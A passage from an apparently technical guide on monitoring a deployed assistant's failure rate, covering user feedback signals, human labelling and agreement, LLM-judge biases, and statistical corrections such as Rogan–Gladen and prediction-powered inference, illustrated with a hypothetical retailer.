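The 79% figure probably overstates how often users stay silent about failures in longer conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to object in the chat. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. But those conversations ended with the new answer, so this test can't show whether people complain more or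 less about current models.

People who rate conversations are not typical users, and they don't always reward accuracy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 ratings from Claude users, of which 79.8% were positive. The share was higher for conversations that showed signs of a user adopting false beliefs because of the assistant. A retailer that scored its assistant by thumbs-up ratings could likewise reward confident false promises about returns if customers gave their ratings before trying to return anything.

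Trends in ratings are ambiguous too. The positive share of Claude ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The rise could come from better models, or from a change in who gives ratings or what they choose to rate. The researchers point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, other problems make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more common.

The design of the page also affects the ratings. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. Some products asked for both positive and negative ratings on the web but only negative ones on mobile, so their ratings would look worse if more customers used phones. In tests with 13 eBay users, some of those given a scenario involving serious harm skipped the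 thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for a way to report the problem or contact support. A thumbs-down count may therefore miss some of the worst failures, so the retailer should also collect the complaints its support staff receive.

A lack of feedback and a regenerated response are just as hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy a response, and that some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction. A customer who regenerates an answer may have spotted an error or may only want a shorter version.

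Feedback is still valuable for discovering failures that the operator hasn't thought to measure. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), models revised responses with and without the user's comments. They fixed significantly more of the problems when they had the comments, but judge models often rated the worse response above the corrected one. An operator that relied only on a judge could miss the same problems in its own traffic.

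Software can look for dissatisfaction in customers' messages, which covers more conversations than ratings do. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each follow-up message and got a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provided. The labels matched human judgement 75% of the time overall and 85% for negative messages. Nam and colleagues caution that sentiment reflects the user's perception, since people can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a wrong one.

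Detecting quieter dissatisfaction is harder. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with users' own reports of whether they were dissatisfied. In the English data, 17.8% of the labels indicated dissatisfaction, so flags placed at random would be right that often. The best detector's average precision was up to 15 percentage points higher, so most of its flags were probably still wrong.

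*TRACE* (2026) describes how to use such signals to choose sessions to investigate. A thumbs-down, a failed tool call or an abrupt exit is enough to select a session. Weaker signals, such as a user rephrasing a question, get a weight of 0.8 or 0.5, which the software multiplies by its confidence that the signal is present. A session goes to the next stage, which looks for the cause, if its highest score is at least 0.7. A signal with a weight of 0.8 therefore qualifies only if the software is at least 87.5% confident, and one with a weight of 0.5 never qualifies alone.

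The retailer should leave conversations chosen this way out of the failure rate unless it knows how likely each one was to be sampled. For *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, Microsoft researchers drew about 100,000 conversations uniformly and another 100,000 from those with a rating. They based most of their analysis on the first set because the second could have "strong selection bias". Pinterest also has reason to track both confirmed user reports and estimated rates of violating content, since the two correlate only weakly.

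The retailer can still use complaints to estimate a rate by treating them as a stratum and reweighting, as in the example of the 2,000 responses marked unhelpful. When a complaint reveals a new kind of failure, such as the assistant inventing a restocking fee, the retailer should add it to the written definition and relabel the stored random samples from recent weeks. If the invented fee is common enough to appear in those samples, the retailer can estimate how common it is and roughly when it began.

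## Labelling failures at scale: people, judges and disagreement

Once the retailer has picked its responses, someone has to decide which of them failed, and this is hard to do well. The manager who wrote the returns policy could settle any argument about it, but she has other work. The policy also has gaps, such as whether the 30-day return period for a gift starts at purchase or at delivery. Spotting a swear word takes seconds, but checking a claim about an order takes minutes because someone has to open that order. Reading threats and slurs all day also wears people down. At Pinterest, a model does most of the labelling, and Dobi and colleagues count reduced human exposure to harmful content among the benefits.

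### Labelling guides and gold sets

A labelling guide turns the definition of a failure into instructions that two strangers would apply in the same way. For false refusals, it would include rules for labelling partial answers and replies that ask for an order number. It needs real examples of both failures and non-failures. It also needs a "can't tell" label, because reviewers without one will guess.

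Two reviewers then label the same responses without seeing each other's answers. Where they differ, an expert decides and adds the reasoning to the guide, a step called adjudication. The expert should also read some cases on which the reviewers agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), low agreement suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training didn't work, whereas reviewers who agree with each other but not with the experts probably all misunderstand the policy in the same way. Only a comparison with expert labels will reveal that shared misunderstanding.

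The adjudicated examples become the gold set. At Pinterest, specialists label the gold set, and the company publishes it in numbered versions that never change. A classifier estimates how closely each new candidate resembles the examples already in the set, and the specialists label mostly those that differ from them. The set therefore contains many unusual cases, so, like a set of hard prompts, it can't be used to estimate the failure rate in production.

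*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends 50 to 200 cases for a test set run on every change. For measuring a judge's sensitivity, the number of failures in the set matters most. If a judge catches 90 of 100 known failures, its sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If it catches 18 of 20, its sensitivity is still 90%, but the margin is about 13 points.

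### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*),

where *p_o* is the share of cases on which they agree and *p_e* is the share expected if each had labelled at random, at their own usual rate. Suppose two reviewers label 100 responses. Both mark 40 as failures, both pass another 40, and they split on 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%. Each marked half the responses as failures, so chance alone would give 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

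Kappa is hard to interpret when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows their results on two different samples.

| Share of responses that fail | Raw agreement | Kappa | Flagged by both, of those flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 97.9% | 0.28 | 17% |

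The reviewers are equally skilled in both rows. In the second, about two-thirds of each reviewer's flags are false alarms, and the two reviewers rarely raise the same false alarm. A low kappa on random traffic and raw agreement of 98% are therefore both weak evidence of the guide's quality. The retailer should measure agreement on a sample with plenty of failures and report the share of failures alongside the kappa.

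### How often people agree

Code can check for most formatting failures, and agreement between people hardly matters there. For factual errors and false refusals, the agreement figures in earlier sections compare people with software, so they don't show how often two people would agree.

Tian and colleagues compared how well single reviewers and a majority vote of three identified disallowed content, using specialists' labels on adult content as the truth. The majority vote caught 4.0 percentage points more of the violations and wrongly flagged 2.8 points fewer of the acceptable items, so individual reviewers make a fair number of mistakes that their colleagues don't share.

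Agreement is lower when the question is vague. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language-technology researchers chose the better of two answers in 400 cases. They agreed on 66.5%, with a kappa of 0.48, even after a third annotator was dropped for poor quality. "Which answer is better?" is a much looser question than "Does this match the 30-day policy?", so the retailer's reviewers should agree more often about return windows, but they may not about whether a reply was condescending.

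### Standards that shift

A reviewer's standards can also change during grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people grade a model's attempts to extract names from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entries were proper nouns. One person gave an acceptable output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and argue that people need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

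Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how far ratings move by having 63 researchers rate the same research proposal twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the overall score was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Agreement (kappa) between a person's first and second ratings was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity. The weight researchers gave each quality in the overall score stayed stable.

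The same study shows how this can mislead an operator. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model to the first round of ratings and had it select new proposals, which seemed to score better in the second round. The gain disappeared once they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated proposal. Research proposals are more open to opinion than refund promises, but it takes little work for the retailer to slip 20 old responses into each week's batch and check whether reviewers still label them the same way.

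Sometimes the standard should change, for example if the retailer decides that leaving out the cost of return postage now counts as a failure. When its policy changes, Pinterest has specialists relabel the whole gold set, which shows exactly which labels changed. It then tests every reviewer and model against the new labels only. If the retailer also relabels stored random samples, as it would for a newly discovered failure, it can see how much of any rise in its failure rate is due to the new rule.

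### Building a judge

A judge's prompt contains the labelling guide for one type of failure, the conversation and the evidence, such as the order record. The judge writes a short rationale and then gives a label.

Asking a judge about one failure at a time helps keep one fault from affecting its other verdicts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score student essays on separate skills. When a model gave all the scores in one call, a general impression of the essay influenced each score, which is known as a halo effect. Using separate calls halved the effect. A judge that checks for every failure at once might likewise mark a rude but accurate reply as false. Code should handle the checks it can settle before a judge handles the rest. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, scored explanations of software bugs on six pass/fail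 criteria. They used a formula to score readability and counted code references to score one of the other criteria.

The guide's wording affects the judge as well. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that short, concrete examples improved agreement between judges and people, while letting a language model expand the criteria cut it by 15–20%. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to improve guides without human labels by having a model rewrite the clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with experts. On medical conversations and chat, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. Judges therefore still need to be checked against a gold set, even when they agree with each other.

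Evidence is mixed on whether asking a judge model for a written rationale improves its agreement with people. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), asking for step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points, but other models gained less. Han and Kim found that grading with the official prompt for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, produced less agreement with physicians than a plainer prompt did, even though the official prompt asks for an explanation first. The two prompts also differed in other ways. A rationale is still worth storing because an engineer can read it to see why the judge flagged a response.

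The team should tune the judge's prompt on one part of the gold set and test it on another, keeping all responses from a conversation in the same part. Suppose it tries 50 prompts that each catch 90% of failures on average, and their mistakes are independent. On a set of 100 failures, the top-scoring prompt will probably catch about 96. The team can find out that this prompt is no better than the others only by testing it on fresh examples.

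Another useful test is to reverse the rule. If the prompt now gives the return window as 60 days, the judge should pass the 60-day answer and fail the 30-day one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed criteria for medical conversations, and the verdict changed correctly in only 17% of cases with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA. A judge that fails this test is relying on something other than the written rule, perhaps its general impression of the answer.

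### Length, tone and family

Judge models differ in whether they prefer longer answers. Soumik showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one nearly three times as long as the other. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Formatting had a larger effect, with four of the five judges strongly preferring text with headings and lists to plain prose. Two human annotators chose the formatted text only 57% of the time.

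Newer judges still have these problems. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran 12 bias tests and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would explain. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o from 2024. Lengthening the better of two answers changed 10 to 19 verdicts in 100 for the five 2026 judges, so padding may now count against an answer.

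The evidence on confident tone is less direct. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and added an explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. This fits the earlier finding that judges accept false reports of success from agents.

Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. Because the judges were ranking the same answers, differences in answer quality can't explain the gap.

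Pass/fail labels, which monitoring mostly uses, reduce judges' self-preference bias compared with head-to-head comparisons but don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used coding problems where automatic tests determined the right verdict. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code at 20 times the rate for unrelated models' code, though its verdicts were 97% correct overall. But on medical conversations, several judges were harder on their own answers than on other models' answers.

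When judges favour answers from their own model family, the cause is probably familiarity with the text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from four older open-weight families each supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. The effect shrank by 61% after they accounted for how predictable the text was to the judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models judge selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style, and self-preference disappeared. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in its panel of judges.

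This bias can mislead the retailer when it changes models. Suppose its judge misses 20% of failures by other companies' models and 30% of failures by models from the judge's own family. If the retailer switches the assistant to that family, the judge catches 70% of failures instead of 80%, so the measured failure rate falls by an eighth even if customers get just as many bad answers. Using a judge from a different family than the assistant helps. So does a panel of judges from several families, though Pombal and colleagues found that this reduces the bias without eliminating it. Three judges that are each right 90% of the time would be right 97% of the time by majority vote if their mistakes were independent. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges tend to make the same mistakes, so real panels gain less.

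### When the judge changes

Updating the judge model can change the measured failure rate more than updating the assistant. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models review the same 24 research papers and told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changes to the prompt or the surrounding software changed any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

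A newer version of a judge model can be more lenient than the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on research proposals. Qwen became more lenient, and Gemma perhaps slightly stricter. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote a specific, sensible rationale for each one, so anyone who read only the rationales would have missed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend different remedies for different types of change.

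| What changed | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Scores move up or down, but the order holds | Adjust the new scores to the old scale |
| Priorities | The two versions rank responses differently | Score the old responses again with the new judge |
| Resolution | Nearly everything gets the same score | Don't use the new judge |

They estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples can distinguish these cases. Sunkavalli found that all five version changes in the essay study shifted scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Checking 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

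Pass/fail labels carry less information than essay scores, so the retailer needs more examples. It could have the judge relabel 100 known failures every day. If the judge now passes ten that it used to fail, and no labels change the other way, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in 500. The retailer can test the alarm beforehand by making the judge's instructions harsher, as *Who Drifted* (2026) did to imitate a silent change in scoring.

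Pinning the judge to a dated version prevents most unexpected changes, but only while the provider keeps that version running. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable halfway through the study. Before a planned switch, the retailer should run both versions on the same stored responses. If the old judge flags 1.0% of them and the new one flags 1.6%, the retailer can attribute a jump of that size on the day of the switch to the change of judge.

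### What labels cost

The table compares the cost of 1,000 labels at the retailer. It assumes that an expert takes three minutes per label at $60 an hour, and that three crowd workers label each response, taking one minute each at $20 an hour.

| Source | Cost per 1,000 labels | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | $3,000 | 50 hours of work |
| Crowd, majority of three | $1,000 | 50 hours, shared among many people |
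| Judge | about $2 to $15 | Minutes to hours |

The judge's cost is close to what researchers have paid. Han and Kim's 129,770 judge calls cost $237, or about $1.80 per thousand, and finished within a day. Soumik paid between $1 and $15 per thousand, depending on the model. Judges that search the web or reason at length cost more. Pinterest reports that judges cut its labelling costs more than tenfold, and Tian and colleagues report a saving of over 30-fold when a judge replaced three-person majority labels.

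If the retailer labels 2,000 responses a day for factual errors, toxic output and false refusals, it needs 6,000 labels. A judge would cost $60 a day at $10 per thousand labels, compared with $6,000 for crowd workers.

### How much to rely on judges

The argument for judges is that they make daily measurement affordable and are often about as accurate as one ordinary reviewer. On Pinterest's gold set, GPT-5 with a balanced prompt was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than a single non-expert. It caught 13.5 points more of the violations but wrongly flagged 16.5 points more of the acceptable items. A different prompt made the same model more cautious about flagging, and it caught 10.3 points fewer of the violations, with slightly fewer false flags. Changing a prompt takes seconds and is much cheaper than retraining a large workforce.

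The three-person majority was still more accurate than either version of GPT-5. The gold set is full of difficult cases, so the judge would make fewer false flags on ordinary traffic. But as with a filter, even a low false-flag rate can produce more false flags than there are real failures.

The argument for using people is that a judge can be consistent and wrong. Sunkavalli found that repeating the same call made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate. On three of four sets of English essays, a second trained reader's scores were closer to the first reader's than the judges' scores were. People are also needed to notice failures that the guide doesn't cover and to supply the labels used to detect when a judge has changed.

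Judges are the better choice when the prompt can quote the evidence, such as a return window, while people are better for new kinds of failure and for dangerous responses, which are few enough to read. Pinterest uses both. It publishes a judge's figures only once they are close enough to majority labels from three people, and afterwards it sends a random part of each day's sample to people. It also tests the judge on new gold examples to see whether content has changed in ways the judge can't handle. It repeats old examples too, because a different result on those points to a fault in the software or the model.

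A small random check finds false flags much faster than missed failures. If 0.5% of the retailer's responses fail and people check 50 random ones a day, they will see seven or eight failures a month, too few to tell whether the judge catches 90% of failures or 70%. Stratified sampling, with extra labels for responses that the judge or a cheaper detector flagged, would give the retailer more failures to check.

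## Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge's mistakes change the measured failure rate, but the retailer can correct for them if it knows the judge's sensitivity *r*, the share of true failures that the judge flags, and its false-positive rate *f*, the share of acceptable responses that it flags. Suppose *r* is 0.90, *f* is 0.02 and 3% of the day's 200,000 responses are failures. The judge flags 5,400 of the 6,000 failures and 3,880 of the 194,000 acceptable responses. That makes 9,280 flags, or a measured failure rate of 4.64%.

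If θ is the true failure rate, the measured rate is

*m* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Moving *f* to the left gives *m* − *f* = (*r* − *f*)θ, so

θ = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.0464 − 0.02) / 0.88, which recovers the true 3%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Some papers on judges define sensitivity for correct answers instead of failures, so their specificity is *r* and one minus their sensitivity is *f*.

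The correction matters most when failures are rare. If only 0.1% of responses fail, the failure rate measured with the same judge is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the true rate. Only 180 of the judge's 4,176 flags are real failures. Dobi and colleagues show that the relative error is *f*/θ − (1 − *r* + *f*), so even a small *f* causes a large relative error when θ is low, while missed failures lower the measured rate by at most a fraction 1 − *r* of the true rate. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge prompts to minimise false flags while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

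*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem at the education company MagicSchool, which runs 21 judges in production. A false-positive rate of 1% was enough to swamp the real failures and overwhelm the analysts reviewing the flags. For critical cases, MagicSchool uses a panel of judges and stops as soon as one passes the response, so most traffic costs little more than a single call. If the retailer required two of its judges to flag a response, and their mistakes were independent, *r* would fall to 0.81 but *f* would fall to 0.04%. A true rate of 0.1% would then be measured as 0.12%, though the improvement is smaller with real panels.

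No correction is possible if *r* and *f* are equal, because the formula then divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate reacted only to missing responses, software errors and a few fixed checks, so it flagged conversations with these defects no more often than good ones. In a set of 220 conversations, the agent's judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the software never passed the judge's verdicts to the gate.

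### How many human labels the correction needs

The retailer has to estimate *r* and *f* from calibration data, which are responses labelled by both the judge and trusted people. If it estimates *f* from 500 acceptable responses, the 95% margin of error on *f* is about 1.2 percentage points. After the correction, that error alone makes the 3% failure rate uncertain by about 1.4 points either way.

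Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes every source of sampling error. With *n* judge labels, *n_a* human-labelled acceptable responses and *n_f* human-labelled failures, the standard error is approximately

√( *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n_a* + θ² *r*(1 − *r*)/*n_f* ) / (*r* − *f*).

The table shows how much each term contributes to the retailer's margin of error.

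| Source of uncertainty | Labels | Margin on the corrected 3%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate, from a sample | 2,000 judge labels | ±1.0 |
| Measured rate, from all traffic | 200,000 judge labels | ±0.1 |
| False-positive rate *f* | 500 acceptable responses | ±1.4 |
| Sensitivity *r* | 100 failures | ±0.2 |

Judging all the traffic instead of 2,000 responses would narrow the total margin only from 1.7 points to 1.4, and at $10 per thousand judged responses it would cost almost $2,000 a day more. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from *f*. Cutting its contribution to 0.3 points would take about 10,000 responses that humans have labelled acceptable.

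The same calibration data are almost useless if the true rate is 0.1%, because the margin is still about 1.4 points and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%. The correction may even give a negative rate if, by chance, the measured rate is lower than the estimate of *f*.

Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small calibration sets by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of human-labelled responses. If the judge wrongly flags none of 500 acceptable responses, the adjusted estimate of *f* is 0.2%, with a margin of 0.4 points. Without the adjustment, the retailer would estimate *f* as zero and assume that its judge never flags an acceptable response. In 10,000 simulated repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the adjusted intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained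 it, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

The split of human labels between failures and acceptable responses also matters. Lee and colleagues' rule, restated for failures, is

*n_f* / *n_a* ≈ (*m* / (1 − *m*)) × √((1 − *r*) / *f*).

With 600 human labels, the retailer should use about 59 failures and 541 acceptable responses, which gives a margin of 1.33 points, compared with 1.75 for an even split. The rule requires rough values of *r* and *f*, so Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of perhaps ten examples of each kind. A gold set built to test whether the judge catches failures will usually have too few acceptable responses for this purpose, but more are easy to find in ordinary traffic.

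### When human labels alone do better

If people have to label hundreds of responses anyway, the retailer could calculate the failure rate from those labels alone. For a random sample of 600 responses with a true rate of 3%, the margin of error would be 1.4 percentage points, the same as with the judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than spending the same human labels on a direct estimate. With a large random calibration set and unlimited judge labels, the judge has the lower variance if

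θ(1 − θ) > [ (1 − θ)*f*(1 − *f*) + θ*r*(1 − *r*) ] / (*r* − *f*)².

For the retailer's judge, the break-even failure rate is about 2.9%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the corrected estimate from the judge has about 25 times the variance of an estimate from human labels alone. The table applies the condition to judges that are equally accurate on failures and acceptable responses.

| Judge's accuracy on each kind of response | Lowest failure rate at which the judge helps |
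|---|---|
| 85% | It never helps |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% |

A highly accurate judge starts to help roughly when failures become more common than its false flags. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers, and human labels alone did better than all seven. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest to matching human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone.

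These results apply to the Rogan–Gladen correction, not to every use of a judge. For rare failures, the retailer can stratify responses by the judge's verdict and have people label a random sample from each group. With a true rate of 0.1%, splitting 2,000 human labels evenly between flagged and unflagged responses would give a margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for a simple random sample. The estimate doesn't use *r* or *f*, because people label both groups. But the interval is again unreliable if the unflagged sample contains no failures, which is likely here.

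### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's failure rate without estimating *r* and *f*. The operator takes the judge's rate on all traffic and subtracts the judge's average error on a random subset that people have also labelled. Suppose people label 2,000 responses and find 50 failures (2.5%), while the judge flags 84 of them (4.2%). The judge's rate is 1.7 points too high on this subset, so the operator corrects its rate for all traffic from 4.64% to 2.94%. The judge's labels help because the judge flags a smaller share of the subset than of all traffic, which suggests that the subset happened to contain fewer failures than usual.

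Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with a tuned version called PPI++, which estimates the rate as

*h* + λ(*m* − *m_h*),

where *h* is the human failure rate on the subset, *m_h* is the judge's rate on the same subset and *m* is its rate on the rest of the traffic. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.57 for the retailer. Part of any gap between *m* and *m_h* comes from chance differences in the number of false flags, so the gap shouldn't count in full.

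The table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the retailer's roughly 200,000 responses, assuming that people label a random 2,000 and the judge labels the rest. Margins are in percentage points. Those for a 0.1% failure rate are rough because the human-labeled sample would contain only about two failures.

| Method | True rate 3% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.75 | ±0.14 |
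| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.74 | ±0.70 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.66 | ±0.62 |
| PPI++ | ±0.53 | ±0.14 |

At a 3% failure rate, PPI++ improves precision about as much as doubling the number of human labels would. At 0.1%, the judge's labels add almost no precision, but they do no harm because PPI++ gives them so little weight. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ does at least as well as either.

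The gap is much wider with weak judges. On Chatbot Arena votes, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and had human labels for 10% of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons. The average 90% interval for a model's win rate was 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. Even the PPI++ intervals are no better than using human labels alone, since 45 labels give an interval about 25 points wide when the win rate is near one half.

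*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends the approach from single estimates to continuous monitoring.

### Limiting the judge's plausible error rates

With few human labels, an estimate can depend on implausible values of *r* or *f*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to prevent this. The method finds the values of θ, *r* and *f* that make the observed labels most probable, using both the human-labelled responses and those with only a judge label. It considers only values of *r* and *f* within limits set by the human-labelled data.

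By default, those limits are 75% credible intervals. If the judge caught nine of ten known failures, for example, the software would restrict *r* to values between about 0.71 and 0.94. The limits tighten as people label more responses. Without limits, the method is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe model responses, the limits reduced mean squared error, which combines variance and bias, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that estimated separate error rates for responses where the judge was more confident and those where it was less confident reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. These gains are roughly equivalent to having 10% and 40% more human labels, and they were largest when labels were scarce.

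If an operator fixes *r* and *f* at the wrong values, the estimate will be biased. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this bias, so the unconstrained method eventually does better. Shen and colleagues show that an error in *f* causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal error in *r*, or about 32 times as much at a 3% failure rate.

### When calibration data differ from traffic

One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction over prediction-powered inference is that it works even when the share of failures in the calibration set differs from the share in deployment. Suppose half the responses in the retailer's gold set are failures. The judge flags 46% of the set, 4 points below the true share, so prediction-powered inference would add 4 points to the measured 4.64% and give 8.64%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 3%, because it calculates *r* from the failures alone and *f*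 from the acceptable responses alone.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the true rate at 50% and varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the prediction-powered estimate became biased. The retailer can use prediction-powered inference safely if it draws the human-labelled subset at random from current traffic or reweights the subset by known sampling probabilities.

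The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the calibration set and in the traffic. This assumption fails if the calibration set is full of difficult cases. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of acceptable responses in the calibration set but only 2% in ordinary traffic, the correction turns a true failure rate of 3% into an estimate of 0.7%. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate *r* and *f* from a random part of the sample they use to measure the failure rate. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting the failure rate within each group and then combining the results. This helps if the mix of groups changes, but it needs enough human labels in every group.

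### Comparing versions with one shared calibration

Operators often want to calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for every new version of the assistant. This is risky because a new version may write in a way that changes how often the judge errs. If its error rates differ from the old version's by Δ*r* and Δ*f*, correcting the new version's rate with the old calibration gives an error of

[ θΔ*r* + (1 − θ)Δ*f* ] / (*r* − *f*),

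where θ is the new version's true failure rate and *r* and *f* are the old error rates. Suppose a new version cuts the retailer's true failure rate from 3% to 2.5%, but its longer answers raise the judge's false-positive rate from 2% to 3%. The measured rate rises to about 5.2%, and the old calibration corrects it to 3.6%. The retailer would reject a version that had improved.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in practice. Judges read two small models' reasoning on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with the models' final answers removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows results with Mistral Large as the judge. Each figure is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

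| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

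In biology, shared calibration made the uncorrected judge's error much worse, and its interval wrongly ruled out any advantage for Gemma. Separate calibration avoided that false conclusion, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated the difference.

Fiedler recommends checking *r* − *f*, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J, for each model before comparing them. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing a calibration. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, yet shared calibration gave a confident wrong answer. A small difference in J is not enough to justify sharing a calibration. Comparing J can also fail to reveal a problem, because J doesn't change if *r* and *f* both rise by one point. That change would add 1.1 points to the retailer's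 corrected rate, so the retailer should compare *f* directly.

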